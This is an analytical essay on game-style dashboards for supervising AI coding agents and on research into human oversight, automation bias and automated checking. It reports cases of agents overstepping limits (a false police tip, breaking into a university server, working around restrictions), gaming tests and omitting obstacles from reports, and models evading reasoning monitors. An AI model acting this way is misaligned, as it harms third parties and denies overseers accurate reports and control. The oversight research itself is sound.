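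*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) tested eight designs of a financial-advice chatbot on 1,256 people. Human-like wording had the largest effect on how human the chatbot seemed, a photo had a borderline effect, and a name alone had none. If the same is true of agents, the wording of an agent's final message may matter more than the name above its head. A game character may have a larger effect than the photo did, though, because it walks around and appears to work.

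People who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more and generally thought its advice less risky to follow. The researchers randomly assigned the designs but not people's impressions of the chatbot, so trust may partly have made it seem more human. Among people who knew little about finance, those who saw the chatbot as more human trusted its competence more and saw less risk, but among people who knew a lot, those who saw it as more human saw more risk.

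This is a concern for products that hope to attract newcomers, as Salomon does with AgentCraft. Experienced programmers might ignore a friendly character or even distrust it. People who can't read the code would be more likely to find it reassuring, and they would have the most trouble discovering that their trust was misplaced.

Trust also has several parts. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 American Reddit users whether an AI assistant seemed able, principled and well-meaning. The assistant appeared beside a Reddit post and displayed one function or three, with or without a short explanation of its output. Displaying three functions made it seem more versatile, but neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably made it seem more intelligent. In a game-style interface, a settler who visits the forge, the mine and the library within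 a minute might likewise look versatile without looking more intelligent.

People who found the assistant more human-like also tended to think it meant well. After Mao and colleagues controlled for how intelligent it seemed, human-likeness wasn't reliably linked to how able or principled people thought it was. This is only a correlation, because they didn't vary how human-like the assistant was. If it holds for game characters, a cute clerk won't convince a developer that an agent is good at programming, but the developer may still think the agent means well. People don't usually check for cheating by someone they think means well, so the developer may not check whether the agent has done something that looks like cheating, such as weakening a test to make it pass.

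Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that human-like design can help people keep trusting a system when it becomes less reliable. That would be a drawback in an agent display, because a developer should trust an agent less after it has made mistakes. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) notes warnings that a human-like body can also make people uncomfortable and less trusting if it suggests more ability than the system has. A small pixel-art figure may largely avoid this problem because it suggests so little ability.

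### Does a busy character suggest progress?

A character's behaviour can suggest things that the trace doesn't show. Age of Agents sorts each session into one of four states: thinking, working, resting or idle. A settler ponders while its agent is thinking and strolls home when, in the website's words, "the day's work is done", even if the agent only weakened a test. A duller label, such as "turn ended", wouldn't suggest that the agent had done its job.

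No study has tested whether people draw such conclusions from a character. The closest evidence is probably from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who suspected that green ticks had made people more confident in wrong answers. A tick is a more direct sign of success than a character walking home, so the effect of a character could be weaker. Viewers also know that game characters move around for decoration, and may not take them seriously.

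Researchers could fairly easily test whether an animated character changes how people judge an agent's work. They could show people the same agent runs with a busy character, a motionless one or a plain label, and ask how far along each agent was and how likely its result was to be right. In some runs, the agent would keep repeating the same failing test. If people gave those runs higher ratings when they saw the busy character, the animation would be misleading them.

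### Calm on a second screen

Belshaw finds the text from his agents "a bit off-putting" because it normally scrolls past so fast, and he calls the game on his iPad "much more chill". He says the game shows him the status of all his agents and when one needs him. This is one person's account of a tool he clearly enjoyed, and he doesn't say whether he misses fewer questions from his agents than before.

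Belshaw says the display is "not just frivolous", presumably because he expects some readers to dismiss it as a toy. That criticism would have some merit if the characters entertain people but convey no more than a status light, though even then they could be more useful than a detailed table that people ignore. Belshaw's note doesn't show whether people keep looking at the display after the first few weeks.

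People who only want entertainment can get it elsewhere. The makers of a trivia game that runs in a corner of the screen while an agent works advertised it in a reply to Belshaw's note. The game might keep a developer at her desk, but her attention would be on the trivia. A game-style display at least entertains her with something connected to her agents.

The Age of Agents website calls the display a "calm, second-monitor view". The user works on something else and notices the display out of the corner of her eye. This works best if the display stays still until she needs to do something, but settlers move whenever their agents change tools. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, an agent made a tool call about every 24 seconds while it was working on a request. Five busy agents would together make one roughly every five seconds. Some of these calls wouldn't move a settler, because it would already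 be in the right building, but most of the movement would still be about things that don't need her attention.

If every movement catches her eye, the display will keep interrupting her. If she learns to ignore movement, she may also miss the settler that has stopped to wait, because one still figure doesn't stand out much among four moving ones. A better design would keep ordinary movement small and slow, and mark an agent that can't continue without her with something much more noticeable, such as a large flashing flag. No experiment has tested this with agents.

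Sound can reach people who aren't looking at the screen, which is when the developers in Long and colleagues' interviews often missed updates. But Lumsden and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which sound effects slowed people down in a visual search task, while points did not. The music and water noises in Gallen and colleagues' fishing game may have contributed to its poorer results, but the game added so many features at once that nobody can tell whether they did.

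Nobody has tested sounds in a game-style agent display either. Going by the same logs, if five agents were always working, one would finish a request about every 50 seconds, and a chime each time would soon annoy anyone trying to concentrate. It would make more sense to play a sound only when an agent is blocked, and to list finished work silently until the developer is ready to review it.

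## Would someone watching the display notice an agent going wrong?

A flag or a chime can draw attention to an agent that has stopped to ask for help. But agents also go wrong while they look busy, and some problems become apparent only after they have reported success. The table uses the online shop to illustrate four kinds of failure.

| Failure | Example | What a display of activity would show |
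|---|---|---|
| The agent is stuck | It waits for an answer, or runs the same failing test ten times | The wait, if the software detects it. The repeated tests look like work |
| It collides with another agent | The discount and receipt agents both edit pricing.py | Two agents in one file, but not whether their edits conflict |
| It does the task badly | It weakens the free-shipping test | An edit, then a finished task |
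| It does something it shouldn't | It emails real customers to try out a discount code | An agent using the terminal |

A display can show that an agent is waiting or that a file is shared, because both are part of the agents' activity. But the developer can recognise bad work only by comparing the result with what it should have been, and a forbidden action only if she knows what the agent was allowed to do.

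The display can also make an agent that has gone wrong look fine. An agent that stops at an obstacle shows up as blocked. If it breaks a rule to get past the obstacle, it shows up as working, and if it ignores the obstacle and hands in poor work, it shows up as finished. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported behaviour like this in autumn 2026.

### A false tip to the police

On the night of July 18, 2026, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information about a case and had seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police hadn't known about it. It had gone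 to spam and never reached a homicide investigator.

In an automated test, the agent made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the agent was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The page had no description of the killer for anyone to match. Anthropic had told the agent never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

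Someone watching this run in Age of Agents would probably have seen the settler go to the mage tower, as it does for any web research. In Pixel Agents, neither of the two poses would have distinguished a false police tip from ordinary work. A map of a project's files would not have shown the police website.

A plain line of text saying that the agent had submitted a form to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com would have alarmed a viewer at a glance. A display could make such lines prominent by separating actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or submitting a form, from actions that only read something. The software would sometimes misclassify an action, because an agent can use similar terminal commands for both kinds.

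Even a good list of outside actions would have missed some of the other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, which Bot Mutiny also describes, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, and found a flaw in that code that let it run commands on the server. The university's name would have looked normal in a list of contacts, since the agent had a good reason to use a tool there. To notice the problem, a person would have had to read and understand the commands.

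Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A display that draws attention to agents only when they are blocked can miss this. If the agent had given up on the university's tool and asked for help, its card would have started blinking, but because it broke in, the display would still have shown it as working.

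Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company's report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they happened. If such incidents are rare, someone could watch agents for months without seeing one. The vigilance experiments suggest that people would be bad at spotting one when it happened.

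### Obstacles that agents don't mention

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a less dramatic problem with two models released in November 2026. In two tests, they were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra not to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore behave better in some ways and still report its work less completely. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

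In the shop, the developer might ask an agent to update prices from a supplier's new list. The agent looks for the list, gets an error because the file doesn't exist, raises last month's prices by a plausible amount and reports that it has updated them. A settler's route, a green card and a summary of the final message would all fail to show that the file was missing.

The trace would still contain the error, so a display could do better here than with the police tip. VibeTrace would colour the failed action red. But agents often run into harmless errors, and a developer who opens several of them for nothing may stop looking. The software could instead check whether the agent later opened the file it had failed to find. If it hadn't, the finished card could show "supplier list never opened" next to "prices updated". This would raise some false alarms, since agents sometimes look for files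 they turn out not to need, but it would direct her to a specific discrepancy.

### Why people stop checking

Both cases are more worrying because research on older kinds of automation suggests that people often don't check beyond the status on the screen. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on two forms of over-reliance. Complacency is checking an automated system too little, which leads people to miss its failures. Automation bias is giving too much weight to a system's advice or alerts. It can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to do the wrong thing because the system recommended it.

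A developer using a dashboard could make both mistakes. She might leave a session unopened because its card isn't blinking, or merge a bad edit because the session's card is green.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for people's attention, as they normally do for someone running five agents. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias either. Their explanation was largely about attention, since people can look at the right information without taking it in. A warning in the corner of the screen to check all AI output is therefore unlikely to help much.

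This may not be a failing. Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor machines, argued that missing a fault doesn't prove someone was complacent, because nobody can look at everything. In his view, they were complacent only if they checked less often than the system's reliability justified. Suppose one finished task in 100 contains a serious mistake, and a five-minute check would catch it half the time. The developer would need 200 checks on average, or nearly 17 hours, for each mistake she caught. That would be a poor use of her time if the agents were fixing typos, but probably a good one if a mistake could overcharge every customer.

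Someone watching the display doesn't know the agents' true error rate. She doesn't count the mistakes she misses when she judges how reliable her agents are, so each missed mistake makes it seem more reasonable to check less.

### What users approve and interrupt

Claude Code normally asks for permission before it takes certain actions, which gives users a chance to catch a bad one. Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of them may have deserved approval, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. But someone who has approved the last 30 requests will probably read the next one less carefully than the first.

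Many users stop approving individual actions. In research on agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible and fairly encouraging, because it would mean that people who hand over more control still supervise the agent. They might also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, or because interrupting is the only way to step in when an agent never asks for permission.

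About a third of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and about a sixth were because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. An activity display could help people notice slow or frozen agents, but they usually have to read what an agent is doing to notice that it lacks context. The research couldn't measure how often people should have interrupted but didn't.

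On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so much of the oversight in these sessions began with the agent. An alert is a good way to pass on such a question, but it doesn't help when an agent works around a restriction or doesn't mention a missing file.

### Would it help to show the agent's reasoning?

Besides activity, a display could show an automated system's goals, reasoning or expectations to the person responsible for it, which researchers call transparency. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, though results varied with the task and with how well the designers had built the information into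 the main display.

Van de Merwe and colleagues didn't extend this conclusion to people who only monitored a system. This matters for a calm game on a second screen, where the viewer mostly has nothing to decide. A developer who reviews an agent's plan before it starts is better placed to benefit.

One of the clearest experiments, by Joseph Mercado and colleagues in 2016, had participants direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, software offered a recommended plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software hadn't taken into account outside information, such as the commander's intent.

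The first version of the display gave basic information about the plans. Another added the software's reasoning, and the fullest also showed what the software was uncertain about. As the display showed more, participants made better choices, trusted the software more and found the display more usable. They took no longer to respond and reported no increase in workload.

These results support showing a developer an agent's reasons and uncertainty. They offer less support for showing its movements, since even the plainest display in the experiment described the plan, and showing a settler at a forge doesn't. Participants also had advantages that a developer may lack. They had to make a decision in every mission, had the outside information that exposed the bad plans, and used software that was wrong often enough to keep them suspicious.

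In the free-shipping example, the shop's policy is the outside information. Without it, the agent's reasoning might just make a bad edit sound sensible, as the checklists in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study may have made wrong answers sound sensible.

### An automated manager

AgentGUI, the pixel-art office, includes an automated manager, a second AI model that can inspect an agent's work when the user asks or at set intervals when the agent's desk is idle. The manager breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the agent's trace and files, and judges whether the work meets each criterion. If the work meets them all, the manager marks the task as solved. Otherwise, it writes a report and tells the agent to read it and continue.

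Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on a made-up patient's medical chart, which contained 98 files. An agent had to compile data from the chart into 15 result files. A simple program then checked whether all 15 existed. If any were missing, the manager audited the work and the agent tried again.

The researchers did this 50 times with each of four models from the same family. The names in the table give each model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. The last column is calculated from the published percentages, assuming that they count whole runs.

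| Agent's model | Complete at first | Complete after one audit | Incomplete runs that the audit repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 10% | 26% | 8 of 45 |
| 2B | 54% | 70% | 8 of 23 |
| 4B | 44% | 78% | 17 of 28 |
| 9B | 92% | 98% | 3 of 4 |

The 4B model improved most, partly because of a technical fault. Zhao and colleagues think it tended to save files using full file paths, which its protected workspace rejected, so some of its results didn't reach the folder until the manager pointed out that they were missing. An automated check is useful here because a game-style display would have shown the agent writing files, and only a look in the folder could show that they weren't there.

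The manager also used few tokens, less than 1% of the total with each model. But it was a 27B model, three times the size of the largest agent it inspected. A developer who already uses the strongest model available can't use a stronger one to check it.

### Why the existence of a file proves so little

The program that scored the runs would have accepted 15 empty files, or a summary with the wrong age for the patient or a drug dose ten times too high, as long as the files had the right names. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment measured only how much the agents completed, not the quality of their work, and attribute this to the limits of small local models.

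The test was even easier because the manager inspected a run only after the scoring program had found something missing. It never had to judge whether the contents of a complete set of files were wrong, so the results don't measure how often it would have approved bad work or rejected good work. The test also didn't compare the manager with a much simpler tool that sends the agent the scoring program's list of missing files, which might have repaired as many runs.

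The manager could be stricter than the program, because it reads the files and writes its own criteria, but this would depend largely on what those criteria were. If it checked the free-shipping fix by whether all 12 tests passed, it would approve the weakened test. To check whether a $50 order ships free, it would have to run the shop's code, and it would find the bug.

A better experiment would give the manager work that looks complete, some of it sound and some with known faults. Zhao and colleagues' quiz already produced one suitable case, the run in which the agent copied the practice answers into its prompt against its instructions. Its score of 100% on the practice questions would impress a manager that looked at nothing else, but one that compared the prompt with the instructions should reject the work.

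### Checks at a scale nobody could watch

Automated checks have an advantage when there are too many agents for anyone to follow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, separate from the police tip, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by having an agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and found the fourth case, from January, among them.

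It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. A person working without a break and spending one minute on each of those would need more than 17 years. The search found the same four cases again and no others as serious.

That is far beyond what any display could help a person do. It also shows how a check can fail without anyone noticing. The first search gave no sign that it had missed a group of transcripts, and the later search could pass on only what its first scan flagged as internet access. The second stage relied on a Claude model to review the work of Claude models, and the reviewer might share some of their blind spots.

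These searches found harm after it had happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that works while an agent is running. If the agent aggressively probes or tries to escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For a forbidden action, this is much better than a display, because a person who saw the police tip appear on a screen would already have been too late to stop it.

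Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case in its October report. This result is encouraging, but the test was not hard because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour reliably.

Models may also learn to evade checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A check on what an agent has done, such as which files it changed or which forms it submitted, is harder to evade than a check on what it wrote about its intentions.

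### Do people watch less when software is checking?

If the developer knows that a manager inspects every finished task, she will probably inspect fewer herself. Whether this leaves her better off depends on how many mistakes the manager catches and how much she cuts back her own inspections.

Suppose someone supervising agents catches half of their mistakes by reading their work. She then adds a check that catches 30% of the mistakes, relaxes, and finds only 20% of those it misses. Together they catch 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%, less than the 50% she caught alone. If the check caught 60%, the total would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%, and she would be better off despite reading less. The mistakes that the check misses may also be harder for a person to spot, which would make both totals too high.

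A weak check with a reassuring green tick can do harm. A check for missing files catches no errors inside the files, so if the tick leads a viewer to read them less, she will miss more of those errors. The label should read "all 15 files present", without words like "verified" or "solved".

A strong check is usually worth having even if people rely on it, especially when it can block an irreversible action. There is also a strong case for adding one to an activity display, because the display alone does little about bad work. In the ParallelPilot experiment, for example, developers were better informed but felt little more in control.

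Direct access to evidence can reduce the risk of over-reliance if it makes a real check quick. When a manager reports that a $50 order ships free, the developer should be able to click on the claim and see the order, the charge and the relevant line of the policy. Ideally, the software would produce that evidence by running the shop instead of quoting the agent's final message. She should also see what the manager didn't test. People may still accept the verdict without clicking, so the software might require her to look at the example order before she can merge a change to prices.

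She could also pick sessions at random from those that passed every check and read them carefully. This would show her how much the checks miss, which she can't learn from a quiet display or a row of green ticks. She would have to read many of them, though, because even if she found nothing wrong in 60, the true rate of bad sessions could still be as high as about 5%.
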